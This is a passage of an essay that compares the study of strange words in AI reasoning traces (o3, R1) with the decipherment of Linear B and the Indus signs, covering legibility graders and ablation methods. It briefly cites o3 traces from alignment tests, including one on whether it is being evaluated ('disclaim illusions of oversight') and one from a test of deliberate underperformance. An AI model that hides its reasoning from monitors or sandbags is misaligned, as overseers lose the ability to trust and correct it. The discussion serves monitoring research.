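Selection is harder to detect. 1a3orn suspected that the published examples of strange reasoning were something like the oddest one in a thousand. Another commenter replied with frequency counts, in which "Redwood" appeared up to 0.35 times per thousand reasoning tokens in alignment tests. Schoen added that his team had nearly always printed randomly chosen examples beside the hand-picked ones. 1a3orn conceded that the words are very common but still thinks that the passages people see are selected. Both points can be right, because a count over all the traces measures how common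 a word is, while a few striking passages can give a false idea of how it is normally used.

A company that saves every token as its model produces it can meet the condition of sound copies more fully than any student of inscriptions. Outsiders can come close with open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download and run to generate complete traces. But errors can still enter the text while the model is producing it.

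### A faulty copy of R1

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a Qwen model, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their traces before giving a coherent answer. Claude models' traces were more legible. Traces were less legible on harder questions, and larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained in the same way. When Jose cut off the reasoning where it fell below a threshold of legibility and made the models answer from the text before that point, accuracy fell by 53%. He took this to suggest that the illegible text contributed to the answers.

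Jose used R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host models. nostalgebraist had often used R1 the same way and found its traces fluent, even on hard questions. Jose's examples included "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". nostalgebraist thought this looked like "token soup", which resembles a random draw from the model's whole vocabulary and appears when a host has set R1 up incorrectly. Token soup appears in final answers as well as in reasoning. o3's traces, by contrast, keep repeating the same few words.

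Jose first responded that, as he remembered it, the hosts with readable traces were the ones labelled as running quantized copies, which round the model's numbers to save memory. If so, the readable traces came from the degraded copies. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) reran the experiment with Jose's code. The saved settings showed that Jose's traces had come from a host called Targon, which apparently ran a quantized copy too. The rerun first used two hosts, Azure and Novita, but Azure often returned empty answers, so nostalgebraist used only Novita, which also quantizes.

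In both experiments, R1 received each of the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, three times, without the multiple-choice options. OpenAI's GPT-4o then graded the traces, giving higher scores to less legible text.

| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (nostalgebraist) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
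| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The accuracy figures matter most because they help show which copy was at fault. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so there was no official version to compare with. But a badly configured model should do worse at its task, and Targon's copy did. On the questions where its traces had averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's.

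Jose found this convincing. He accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have compared the hosts' accuracy before choosing one. He also mentioned separate feedback that the grader had given inflated scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, though he thought this was a smaller problem.

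He still defends part of the paper, arguing that Targon's lower accuracy doesn't show that the strange text was useless, because illegible reasoning could help a model even if legible reasoning would have helped it more. When he sampled 100 questions 100 times each, more legible traces were hardly more likely to be correct overall, although legibility correlated with correctness on many individual questions, positively on some and negatively on others. He also thinks, without much confidence, that the Qwen results depend less on the host. nostalgebraist agrees with the first point and suspects that Targon's gibberish contributed almost nothing, but didn't test this. The rerun didn't repeat the cutting experiment either, so the 53% figure has no independent check.

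The finding about size also looks doubtful for R1. In Jose's results, R1 scored 4.30 and the smaller models trained to imitate it scored about 3.3. With a score of 2.28, R1 would be more legible than the smaller models, unless their hosts were faulty as well.

Without the evidence from R1, there is much less reason to think that reasoning as strange as o3's is common outside OpenAI. The episode also shows how little a reader can learn from the text alone. Jose's traces were complete and he had transcribed nothing by hand, but a technical fault probably produced some of what he was studying.

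### Scoring legibility

Several other studies use a language model as the grader but give it different instructions. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) ask the model to score each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person who speaks the user's language could follow the trace unaided, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A complete solution in German to a question in English gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. To test the grader, the researchers damaged good traces by encoding them, replacing words with nonsense or imitating the strange style that Schoen and colleagues had found. Legibility scores fell to half the maximum or less.

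R1 scored 99.2% of the maximum for legibility on this scale. Selection explains part of the contrast with Jose's results, because Emmons and colleagues graded only traces that led to correct answers, and 42 of Jose's 60 least legible traces led to wrong ones. Faulty hosting is a likelier explanation than selection for the other 18, since Emmons and colleagues found no trace from any model that scored below 2.

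Graders can also rate text as illegible when it is only difficult. Emmons and colleagues instructed their grader to accept confused reasoning as long as a person could follow it, but it still lowered scores for passages that were "repetitive and circular". In nostalgebraist's rerun, only three traces scored as high as 5. GPT-4o's criticism of one was that it contained complex chemical notation, which might confuse readers who didn't know it. The notation was SMILES, a standard way of writing molecules as strings of characters, and a chemist could read it.

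*CLORE* (2026) averages the judgements of three models, which reduces the influence of any one model's quirks. But it asks them what percentage of a trace is "illegible or task-irrelevant", so a clear digression, such as Astra's sunlight on a wooden desk, would count the same as gibberish. None of these scores is likely to detect a familiar word with an altered meaning, such as "watchers".

Roytburg and colleagues use a test rather than an opinion. They show a weaker model the problem and the beginning of a stronger model's trace, let it continue, and check whether it reaches the correct answer. They repeat this with longer and longer portions of the trace. Their score, first-order transfer utility, is the average of μ(x) over x = 2, 4, …, 100, where μ(x) is the weaker models' average accuracy after seeing the first x% of the steps. A high score means the trace was useful from early on. Sullivan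 and Koller's legibility test worked on a similar principle.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the method to about 84,000 traces from 12 open models, with two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, as the readers. GPT-OSS-120B solved the problems most accurately but ranked eleventh for transfer utility, even though Emmons and colleagues' grader had found its traces 99.7% legible. R1 ranked third. GPT-OSS-120B probably scored low because it writes concisely and leaves out steps that a weaker model needs. Plain English with missing steps can therefore score low, so a low score alone doesn't show that a model is using a reasoning dialect.

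The score has some practical value. The researchers inserted errors into some mathematics traces and asked Phi-3-Mini to identify them. The traces it flagged were more often the altered ones when they came from models with high transfer utility (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). On GPQA, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for trace length. They attribute this to the small models' lack of scientific knowledge, since a reader who doesn't know the chemistry can't check it, however clearly the trace is written.

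## Whether the strange words carry meaning

Even a faithful copy may record marks that mean nothing, and a scholar who expects writing can still read a word in them. Persson did this with the jar from Asine. He matched the marks on its rim with signs of the classical Cypriot syllabary, which people on Cyprus used to write Greek about five centuries or more after the jar was placed in its tomb. Chadwick reports that most of the result looked little like Greek, but one sequence came out as po-se-i-ta-wo-no-se. Under Cypriot spelling rules, this could stand for Poseidawonos, "of Poseidon".

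Under those rules, one string of syllables may fit several Greek words, because a sign for ta can also represent da or tha, and the vowel in a final se is silent. Persson also had to choose which Cypriot sign each mark resembled, and specialists in the Cretan scripts were less confident in his choices than he was. Ventris, who examined the jar, saw irregular marks without clear breaks between them, trailing off at one end into a series of curves. He thought an illiterate person might have been imitating the look of writing. Linear B later counted against Persson's reading too, because its scribes wrote this form of the god's name as po-se-da-o-no.

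Anyone who studies reasoning traces has to look at how the model uses a strange word, and what happens without it, to tell whether the word carries meaning. The shape of the marks won't help, because a model can only write tokens from its vocabulary, so "marinade" is as well formed in a meaningless loop as in a recipe.

### Order in the Indus inscriptions

Scholars have argued over the same question for the whole Indus corpus. In 2004 the linguist Richard Sproat and two colleagues proposed that the signs were religious or political symbols and did not record speech. Rao, Yadav and colleagues, in *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script*, replied in 2009 by measuring how far each sign limits the choice of the next. Their measure was conditional entropy,

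C = −Σ P(i) × Σ P(j | i) × ln P(j | i)

where P(i) is the frequency of sign i and P(j | i) is the probability that sign j comes straight after it. The first sum runs over i and the second over j. If every sign has only one possible successor, C is zero. If any of the 417 signs in their list can follow any other with equal probability, C is ln 417, or about 6.03.

Languages fall between these limits because grammar and spelling restrict what can come next without fully determining it. Rao and colleagues measured about 7,000 signs of Indus text and found a value close to those for Sumerian and Old Tamil, and between those for English letters and English words. DNA and protein sequences scored higher, and a Fortran computer program scored lower. The researchers also created two artificial sets to represent the two main kinds of non-linguistic system. The completely random set scored highest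 and the completely rigid one lowest. They concluded that these results made it more likely that the Indus signs represent language.

Sproat, in *Ancient Symbols, Computational Linguistics, and the Reviewing Practices* (2010), objected that hardly any working symbol system is completely random or completely rigid. He got a very similar result from random text in which some signs were much more common than others but no sign depended on the one before it. For example, if four signs appear in random order with frequencies of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, their conditional entropy is 0.94 out of a maximum of 1.39, an intermediate score even though the order carries no information.

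Rao, Yadav and colleagues (2010), in *Entropy, the Indus Script, and Language*, replied that they had never offered entropy as proof. They compared it to glimpsing stripes in a jungle, which could belong to a zebra but make a tiger more likely. They also pointed to other script-like features, such as the signs appearing on many kinds of object, and reported that blocks of up to six signs also resembled language, whereas Sproat's random text did not.

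The analogy depends on how common stripes are among the other animals. In terms of probability, a score changes the odds of language by the factor

P(score | language) / P(score | no language)

and if the two probabilities are equal, the score is worthless. Rao and colleagues had compared the Indus signs with DNA, music and Fortran, but the real alternative was some other set of symbols that people had made. Sproat, in *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems* (2014), collected seven such sets, including totem poles, the painted stars on Pennsylvania barns and rows of weather-forecast icons, and compared them with a range of writing systems. The two groups were thoroughly mixed, both on conditional entropy and on longer blocks. Symbols of gods on Mesopotamian boundary stones, which Rao and colleagues had expected to be nearly rigid, had the highest conditional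 entropy of all, though the small size of that corpus probably inflated the figure. Chinese had the lowest.

In *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*, Raghavendra (2026) built a counterexample called SIGIL, an invented system of administrative emblems with a corpus of 3,000 inscriptions. A text might name a god, an office and an allowance of goods, but no sign stands for a sound or a word. SIGIL's conditional entropy was 3.61, between those of English letters (2.42) and English words (3.92). Raghavendra also did what Persson had done, but on a large scale. A computer search found sign values that divided 83% of the texts into English dictionary words, 88% into Sanskrit and 68% into Tamil.

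Raghavendra knew the published statistics when designing SIGIL, so it can't show how often real emblem systems would pass. But it does show that a system can pass the tests without encoding language. Nair (2026), in *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?*, found that the Indus signs matched neither of two other simulated systems, one heraldic and one administrative, on four properties at once. This leaves open the possibility that the signs are writing but doesn't establish it, since a third kind of emblem system might match.

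SIGIL has meaning without language. In a reasoning trace, order could arise without either, because training can fix a sequence of words as a habit. This limits a test that 1a3orn suggests. If a model really thinks in its strange words, 1a3orn expects their frequencies to follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, under which a few words are very common and a great many are rare:

ln f = a − b × ln(r + c)

Here f is the frequency of the word ranked r, and a, b and c are constants. The constant b is 2.59 for the Indus signs, 2.57 for SIGIL and about 1.15 for English words. So o3's words could fit the law without being a language, but a clear failure to fit would be evidence that they aren't one.

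Statistics may be more useful for raising doubts. Sproat's most successful measure is the share of repeated signs in a text that come right after the sign they repeat. In A A B A C D B, three signs repeat an earlier one, but only the second A comes right after its match, so the score is 0.33. Most of the writing systems scored below 0.10 and most of the non-writing systems scored above it, but Sumerian, which is certainly writing, scored 0.67. The chain of "illusions" and "marinade" from o3 also scores 0.33. One line is far too little to classify, and English words differ from signs, but long loops of one word would score very high.

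### Four possibilities

A strange word in a trace may have a new sense, or it may be a habit left over from training, a placeholder that gives the model more room to compute, or a symptom of breakdown. These possibilities concern what the word does now, whereas 1a3orn's six causes concern how it got there. A word's role can also change. 1a3orn and Schoen both think a word could start as an accident and become useful later.

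Some of o3's odd phrases seem to have a new sense. In one trace from before its safety training, o3 is working out the expected answer to a test question about whether the model is being evaluated. It writes that ChatGPT is "designed to disclaim illusions of oversight". "Disclaim" can be read as "deny" here, so the whole phrase would mean denying that anyone is watching. Schoen would be very surprised if these odd words never meant anything, and says that people can often more or less follow what "disclaim illusions of" means.

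One sign of habit is that "marinade" appeared 114 times in a test of whether o3 would underperform on purpose, and 100 of those were in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". The fixed order suggests that the strange words aren't interchangeable padding, but a sequence can have a fixed order without having a meaning, as the Indus dispute showed. The 100 uses also amount to only one context for anyone trying to work out what "marinade" means. Training can produce such habits. Meta reported that gibberish usually lowered the rewards of its coding model CWM and declined early in reinforcement learning, but that it could increase later, once some successful attempts happened to contain it.

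Breakdown is the easiest of the four to recognise. nostalgebraist gave o3 a string of words it often uses, including "marinade", "vantage" and "Myself", and told it to keep thinking until it had worked them out. o3 counted letters, tried ciphers and looked for synonyms. It decided that the string was nonsense, then fell into a loop of the same words, writing one 14-word phrase 14 times before it added "(lol)" and changed its approach. It never connected the loop with the string it was supposed to explain. nostalgebraist concludes that any computation the loop may have done was very inefficient.

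Even a breakdown might help the model. In another trace, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" many times, writes "Ok I'm going insane", and then recovers and answers. 1a3orn suggests that a long stretch of filler may push a failed line of reasoning far enough into the past for the model to try a new one. If so, the strange words should come in large blocks, and models that can break off to use a tool should produce fewer of them.

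### Strange words in a prompt

A LessWrong user tested how o3 responds to reading its own strange words. The user asked for a new kind of sudoku and scattered phrases such as "disclaim marinade disclaim illusions" through the request. o3 designed the puzzle without mentioning the phrases. When the user used "glitch quantum glitch syntax" instead, o3 commented on the odd words, and they affected its answer. The user guessed that o3's own words worked like padding, shifting the model's activations in some simple direction without carrying meaning.

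A second user reran the "glitch" prompt and got a much weaker effect, only a remark about using few starting digits "for a more glitchy feel". When the same user tried near-synonyms of o3's words, such as "renounce" and "sauce", o3 made one brief, inaccurate remark about them. A "glitch" theme also suits a puzzle better than a "disclaim" theme, which may explain why o3 responded to one and ignored the other. Both users saw summaries of the reasoning, which could have omitted a comment on the words, and neither reported many runs.

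Even a larger experiment would test only how o3 treats the words in a user's message, and o3 might treat them differently in its own reasoning. Schoen similarly argues that o3's failure to explain its vocabulary in nostalgebraist's test doesn't show that it can't use those words. People also follow grammar rules that they couldn't state.

### Filler that improves the answer

Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and later tokens can draw on the activations from earlier ones. Placeholder tokens, even dots, can therefore let the model do more computation before it has to answer. They can't fully replace written steps, because a dot doesn't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer for the model to build on, as a written result does.

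In 2024 Pfau and colleagues showed that meaningless filler improved models' performance on some problems whose parts could be worked out in parallel, but only if the models had been trained with filler. Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, examined a tiny four-layer model trained this way to decide whether any three items in a list added up to zero. Its early layers ranked the numbers of the calculation highest. By the last layer the filler dots ranked first, but the numbers often still ranked second, and Bharadwaj recovered the hidden steps by always choosing the highest-ranked token that wasn't filler. That filler did have something like a translation, but the training data had mixed dotted examples with ones that spelled out the steps, so the model had already learned how to write them.

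More recent models can benefit from a fixed sequence before the answer without special training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code. They stopped the models from writing out their reasoning and put a sequence such as a list of animals, the digits of pi or the Fibonacci numbers before the answer. Many models improved, by up to 13 percentage points.

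The choice of filler mattered, but the fillers' ordinary meanings don't explain how. For Qwen3-235B, every kind of filler helped with counting variables and none helped with nested arithmetic. On multiplication, the kinds that hurt most when the prompt had no worked examples helped most when it had ten. On counting variables, animal names helped a lot and Fibonacci numbers helped little. Baherwani and colleagues copied activations from the animal names into a run that used Fibonacci numbers. Copying those from roughly the first third of the layers recovered over 90% of the difference between the two, but copying them at a single token did not. They could also predict the correct answer better from the activations over the animal names than from those over the numbers.

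This explains how a token can be useful to a model and still have no translation. The list of animals is identical for every problem, so it can't tell a reader anything about the one at hand. If F is the filler and X is the problem, the information that one gives about the other is zero:

I(F; X) = 0

The activations at a word such as "horse" may hold part of the answer, but what they hold changes with each use. A gloss has to stay the same across uses, so no gloss of "horse" could express it. A researcher might still read the activations, but that would not be a translation of the word.

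Filler can help in ways other than providing extra computation. In one multiplication test, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler from drawing on the question, so the model can't have been working on the problem during the filler. The filler still helped, and they suggest that it may have changed how the model distributed its attention.

o3's words also differ somewhat from a fixed list, because o3 chooses them itself and uses different ones on different tasks. They could therefore carry some information even if they mainly serve as placeholders. In a result from the same study that is closer to o3's situation, reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B strong preferences for particular filler, but the filler brought no lasting benefit in tests afterwards. Training can evidently make a model prefer certain words that don't help it.

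### Deleting and resampling the words

Ablation is the most direct way to find out whether strange words in a trace affect the answer.

1. Have the model answer many times from the complete trace, and record how often it is right.
2. Delete the strange words and leave everything else in place.
3. Have the model answer many times from the edited trace, and compare the two rates.
4. Repeat the deletion with an equal number of ordinary words, and then put unrelated filler where the strange words were.

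The last step helps to separate the four possibilities.

| If the words are | Deleting them should | Putting unrelated filler in their place should |
|---|---|---|
| Words with a new sense | Lower accuracy, if the trace doesn't give the same information elsewhere | Fail to restore it |
| A habit | Change little | Change little |
| Placeholders | Lower accuracy | Restore some of it, depending on the filler |
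| A breakdown | Change little or raise accuracy | Bring no further benefit |

The results will probably be less clear than this. Accuracy might fall only because the edited trace is unlike anything the model normally writes. Jose has acknowledged this problem, which would affect his own cutting experiment even without the faulty copy of R1. Accuracy might also stay the same even though the words mattered. If "vantage" led the model to reconsider its plan in the next sentence, deleting the word from the finished trace would leave the new plan in place, and the answer wouldn't change.

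Resampling deals with this by letting the model rewrite everything that follows. *Thought Branches* works on whole sentences. *Thought Branches* (2025) keeps the trace up to a chosen sentence and has the model continue from there many times. It selects the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original, and compares their final answers with those that the model gives when the original sentence is present. The importance of sentence S is

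importance(S) = KL( answers without S ‖ answers with S )

where KL is the divergence used earlier to measure drift. If the model is right 90% of the time with the sentence and 60% without it, and there is only one wrong answer, the importance is 0.31. It is zero if the sentence makes no difference. Because the model writes the replacement text itself, that text is less likely to confuse it than a trace with holes in it.

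A model may express an idea again after researchers remove the sentence that contained it. *Thought Branches* calls this resilience and measures it by how many times researchers must intervene to keep the idea out. It also has a stricter measure of importance, which applies when the idea is absent from the whole trace. The method would need some changes for o3, because an automatic comparison of meaning might not work on a phrase like "vantage illusions parted". Researchers would probably have to reject any continuation that contained a listed word, all the way to the end of the trace.

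Importance is also different from meaning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) applied resampling to two small models trained on R1's output. Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty had more influence than sentences that carried out a calculation or recalled a fact. The calculations still have meaning, but a model that loses one can often redo it, which would keep the calculation's influence score low.

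A calculation may even be irrelevant to the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a small Llama model working on a physics question. Judging by its activations, the model gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.89 throughout 15 written steps, yet its calculation arrived at 0.5 metres per second instead of the correct 1.58. The calculation is readable but doesn't explain the model's choice. Ablation can therefore miss meaningful text, as well as pick out meaningless filler. To show that a word has a particular sense, researchers would also have to replace it with a gloss and find that the gloss works better than filler.

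Outsiders can't run these experiments on o3, because OpenAI doesn't let them edit its reasoning. There is no obvious substitute, because Schoen's team didn't find the vocabulary in GPT-OSS-120B, the OpenAI model that anyone can download. One researcher ran a simpler test on QwQ, giving it complete traces and having it answer from them. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared once the researcher controlled for length.

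Schoen and nostalgebraist are closer on this question than on whether drift is the default. Schoen is almost certain that the repeated, identical sequences have no function and that some other uses of the same words do. Schoen thinks it would obviously be a mistake to remove "Myself" or "Redwood" where o3 uses them in a sentence. nostalgebraist accepts that removing all the strange words would probably disrupt the model, but doubts that the loops are worth the computation they use. On either view, researchers have to check the second condition passage by passage, because a study that pooled every use of "illusions" would mix phrases like "disclaim illusions of oversight" with loops that probably mean nothing.

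## How Kober and Ventris built the Linear B grid

Once scholars are satisfied that a text has meaning, they can ask whether its signs are used regularly enough to work out what they do. Linear B was spelled regularly enough for scholars to learn a great deal this way. By the autumn of 1951, Michael Ventris had arranged about fifty signs in a table according to which ones seemed to share a consonant and which a vowel, although he didn't yet know most of those sounds. This table, called the grid, followed the layout of a much smaller one that Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College in New York, had published in 1948.

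### What the layout of the tablets revealed

Linear B scribes wrote some signs in groups separated by small upright bars, and others singly in front of a number. The grouped signs spell words. The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* counts 87 of these signs, a plausible number for a syllabary. Each stands for a plain vowel, such as *a*, or a consonant and a vowel, such as *pa*. Many of the single signs are recognisable pictures of people, animals and goods.

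The numerals were easy to work out. An upright stroke is one, a horizontal stroke ten, a circle a hundred, a circle with rays a thousand, and a rayed circle with a bar in it ten thousand. A scribe needed fifteen marks to write 12,345.

The pictures and numbers showed that the tablets were accounts. Chadwick explains how scholars could then use the layout to work out roughly what many words meant. If a tablet lists different words, each followed by the picture of a man and the number 1, the words are probably men's names. A word that appears on several tablets with the same picture and larger numbers is more likely to be an occupation, or a phrase such as "men of Phaistos". In 1927 A. E. Cowley noticed that two other words, each with a number, often came after an entry for women. He took them to mean "boys" and "girls", but nobody could tell which was which.

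### Two words for "total"

Kober showed that the word for "total", which scribes wrote in front of a sum, had two forms. They used one form for men and one class of animals, and the other for women, another class of animals, and objects such as swords. Languages with grammatical gender often vary words this way and put objects into the masculine or feminine class.

Her finding also settled which livestock signs were male and which were female. Scribes drew each animal sign in two versions, one with two short bars across its main stroke and one with the stroke split into a fork. Evans and the Finnish scholar Johannes Sundwall disagreed about which version was male. Kober could show that Evans was right because the scribes used the same word for "total" with men and with the animals he had identified as male.

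Scholars refer to Linear B signs by standard numbers, and the two words are 05-12 and 05-31, which differ only in their endings. The University of Cambridge compares this with Italian *buono* and *buona*, the masculine and feminine forms of "good". In a syllabary these would be *bu-o-no* and *bu-o-na*, and the signs for *no* and *na* would look unrelated although they share a consonant. Signs 12 and 31 might also share a consonant, but one pair of words is weak evidence because the endings could be entirely different syllables.

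### Kober's triplets

Kober found stronger evidence in words that had three forms. In *The Minoan Scripts*, Kober (1948) writes the pattern as ABCD, ABCE and ABX, where each letter stands for a sign. A word written ABCD in one kind of list appeared as ABCE in another and as ABX in particular positions on certain long, narrow tablets. She could predict the change for many words, which was important because similar spelling alone proves little. As she pointed out, English "gentian" and "gentile" begin alike but are unrelated.

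These sets of words became known as Kober's triplets. The example below shows one of them with the sounds scholars now assign to the signs. The letter *j* is pronounced like English *y*.

| Form | Signs | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 08-73-30-12 | a-mi-ni-so |
| First long form | 08-73-30-41-36 | a-mi-ni-si-jo |
| Second long form | 08-73-30-41-57 | a-mi-ni-si-ja |

The argument that follows works just as well without the right-hand column.

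1. All three forms begin with 08-73-30, and they appear in the places where forms of one word should appear. They probably have the same stem, the part of a word that stays constant while its endings change.
2. After those signs, the short form has 12 and the long forms have 41.
3. Suppose that the stem ends in a consonant and the endings begin with vowels, as in Latin *domin-us*, *domin-i* and *domin-o*. A syllabary of this kind has no sign for a consonant alone, so a scribe has to write the last consonant of the stem together with the first vowel of the ending. The Latin words would end in the signs *nus*, *ni* and *no*.
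4. Signs 12 and 41 therefore begin with the same consonant and have different vowels.

In this triplet the stem is *amnis-* and the endings begin with *o* and *i*, which is why the signs turned out to be *so* and *si*. But the argument would be the same if the consonant were *t* or *k*.

A second word makes it possible to compare vowels too. The name of the Cretan town Phaistos ends in sign 05 in its short form and has sign 37 in the same place in its long forms. By the same reasoning, 05 and 37 share a consonant. If both names also take the same endings, then 05 and 12 share a vowel, and so do 37 and 41.

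| | First vowel | Second vowel |
|---|---|---|
| First consonant | 37 (later *ti*) | 05 (later *to*) |
| Second consonant | 41 (later *si*) | 12 (later *so*) |

Kober's published chart had five consonants and two vowels, none with an assigned sound. She listed three assumptions behind it: that each sign stood for a consonant and a vowel, either of which might be absent; that the stem included the consonant of the sign that changed; and that all her words took the same endings. She couldn't prove any of them, and wrote that the chart therefore "has no validity". Her assumptions would become credible only if someone built a much fuller chart in the same way and its parts confirmed one another.

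In *Charting the Unknown*, a University of Texas student paper, Wheeler compared the chart with the values scholars now accept. All ten published signs were in the right places, and the two vowels were *i* and *o*. A larger chart in one of Kober's notebooks has ten more signs, mostly in pencil, but she placed fewer of these correctly. For example, she put *ta* in the same column as *we*, and *te* in the same column as *wa*. Palaima credits her with placing about twenty signs correctly, but Wheeler's sign-by-sign comparison doesn't support a number that high.

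### How Kober found them

Kober's articles present the triplets with little explanation of how she found them. Davis and Bronzo (2023), in *Deciphering Kober's Contribution to the Decipherment of Linear B*, say that nobody could describe her method exactly until they worked through her archive. According to the University of Texas at Austin's summary of their findings, *AIA Paper 2024, Ciphers, The Grid, Transfer of PASP Archives* (2024), Kober kept her data on more than 200,000 cards cut from cigarette cartons and discovered the triplets while transferring it to notebooks. She punched holes in the cards by hand so that she could sort them by feature, according to Greek Reporter. Sorting would bring together words that shared a sign, and copying them onto a page presumably made it easier to see that the same three endings recurred.

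Kober was partly wrong about what the three forms were. They are the names of Cretan towns and the masculine and feminine adjectives made from them, like "Athens" and "Athenian". *A-mi-ni-so* is Amnisos, the harbour town of Knossos, and the longer forms describe men, women or things from there. Kober thought the forms were cases of a noun, like Latin *dominus* and *domini*, so she called the pattern the "First Declension".

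This mistake did not invalidate the chart, because her argument required only that the stem end in a consonant and the endings begin with vowels. It didn't matter whether an ending marked a case or turned a name into an adjective.

Ventris had come closer to the truth about the triplets in 1948, when he sent Kober a six-page letter calling the endings "alternative name-formations". Wheeler reports that Ventris was arguing against any inflection, partly because he believed the language was related to Etruscan. Kober was right on the larger point, since the language did have cases, and Ventris later accepted this.

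### How Ventris added more signs

Ventris, an architect, worked on the script in his spare time. He made little progress until 1951, when Bennett published the Pylos tablets and a reliable sign list. He sent his working notes to other scholars as he wrote them, so his mistakes are on record as well as his successes.

Ventris began with where signs appeared in words. Signs 08 and 38 were very common at the beginning of words and rare elsewhere, while 61 was common at the beginning and fairly common at the end. Evans had noticed how often 08 and 61 came first. Because 08 looked like a double axe and 61 like a throne with a sceptre, he guessed that they were silent labels for religious and royal words.

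Ventris had a simpler explanation. In a syllabary, any word that starts with a vowel has to start with a plain vowel sign. Inside a word, most vowels follow a consonant, so scribes write the two as one sign. English "individual" would be *i-ni-di-vi-du-a-la*, which has a plain vowel at the beginning and only one afterwards. Chadwick adds that *a* and *e* follow the same pattern in the Cypriot syllabary, whose values scholars already knew. Signs 08, 38 and 61 did prove to be the plain vowels *a*, *e* and *o*.

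Variant spellings gave him another kind of link. In one personal name, 38-03-31-06-37, a scribe had replaced the initial 38 with 28, and the original was still visible in the clay. Another word appeared both as 08-27-03-20-61 and as 08-27-11-20-61. Someone who writes "atenshun" for "attention" reveals that *tio* sounds something like *shu*, and in the same way 38 probably resembled 28, and 03 resembled 11. A variant doesn't show whether the similarity is in the consonant or the vowel. Signs 38 and 28 turned out to be *e* and *i*, and 03 and 11 turned out to be *pa* and *po*.

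Most of the links came from changes in word endings. In August 1951 Ventris listed 159 words from Pylos that seemed to be inflected. One name, 11-02-10-04-10, ended in 42 where he expected a genitive (the form meaning "of" someone) and in 75 after one word that he took for a preposition. He concluded that 10, 42 and 75 shared a consonant. He was right about 42 and 75, which are *wo* and *we*, but 10 is the plain vowel *u*. Wheeler found that Kober had made almost the same mistake in her notebook, where she put *u* in the row with *wi*. *U* and *w* do alternate in Greek, so the pattern they saw was real but had a different explanation.

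Masculine and feminine words linked signs in both directions at once. Ventris listed four pairs:

| Masculine | Feminine | Later values |
|---|---|---|
| 02 | 60 | ro / ra |
| 12 | 31 | so / sa |
| 36 | 57 | jo / ja |
| 42 | 54 | wo / wa |

The signs in each pair should share a consonant. If all masculine words form their feminines in the same way, the signs in each column should also share a vowel. All four pairs were correct, but Ventris doubted the third because he thought the words ending in 57 might be plurals. In his grid of 28 September 1951, he put 36 and 57 in different rows.

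That grid had five columns for vowels and fifteen numbered rows for consonants, with extra rows for plain vowels and a possible semi-vowel. In November he improved it by noticing that only certain signs came before the ending -10 and suggesting that they all had the same vowel. This let him rebuild a column of eleven signs, of which only sign 55 was wrong.

This work was less orderly than it can sound. Palaima objects that Chadwick's history created a "myth of inevitability", and says that Ventris was still forcing Etruscan-based sound values on the tablets in the final months. In February 1952 Ventris pencilled in consonants for his rows, and many were wrong. Chadwick agrees that Ventris had placed the signs in relation to one another much more accurately than he had guessed their sounds. Because the rows and columns didn't depend on those sounds, Ventris could later throw out the Etruscan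 values without rebuilding the grid.

### The Cypriot syllabary as a guide

The Cypriot syllabary, the related script that Persson had tried on the jar from Asine, seemed to offer a quicker way to find the sounds. Scholars had deciphered it in the 1870s using inscriptions that also had a Phoenician or Greek alphabetic version. Some of its signs look like Linear B signs, and most would-be decipherers started by giving those Linear B signs the Cypriot sounds.

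Only seven Linear B signs can be matched easily with Cypriot signs. For the rest, scholars had to rely on vague resemblances. Myres published a table of thirty-two proposed values, of which eleven were right or nearly right. Kober explained that such matches were likely to mislead because there were so many shapes to choose from. Cypriot signs varied from town to town, giving at least 120 shapes, and people compared these with more than 300 shapes from all the Cretan scripts together, so about thirty loose resemblances meant very little.

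Even a correct match between a Linear B sign and a Cypriot one could lead to the wrong conclusion. Greek words often end in *s*, which Cypriot scribes wrote as *se*, with a silent vowel, so *anthropos* (man) became *a-to-ro-po-se*. Linear B has a sign that closely resembles Cypriot *se* and has the same value, but it rarely comes at the end of a word, and no other sign ends words as often as *se* does in Cypriot. Scholars could reasonably infer that the language wasn't Greek, when in fact Linear B scribes left out the final *s*.

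Evans also found a resemblance that suggested the tablets were in Greek. On a Knossos tablet listing horses, a two-sign word appears before the smaller horse heads, which have no manes. With Cypriot values the word reads *po-lo*, and the Greek for "foal" is *polos*. Chadwick says that Evans rejected this reading, with obvious reluctance, because he was sure the tablets couldn't be in Greek.

### From Amnisos to Knossos

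On 1 June 1952 Ventris circulated a note that he called "a frivolous digression", asking whether the tablets might be in Greek after all. He expected to show before long that they weren't. His starting point didn't depend on Greek. The triplets belonged to a group of words that headed lists of many different goods, often in a fixed order, and weren't personal names. Accounts from the Syrian city of Ugarit listed towns in a similar way, so Ventris supposed that these words were place names, a step Kober had not taken.

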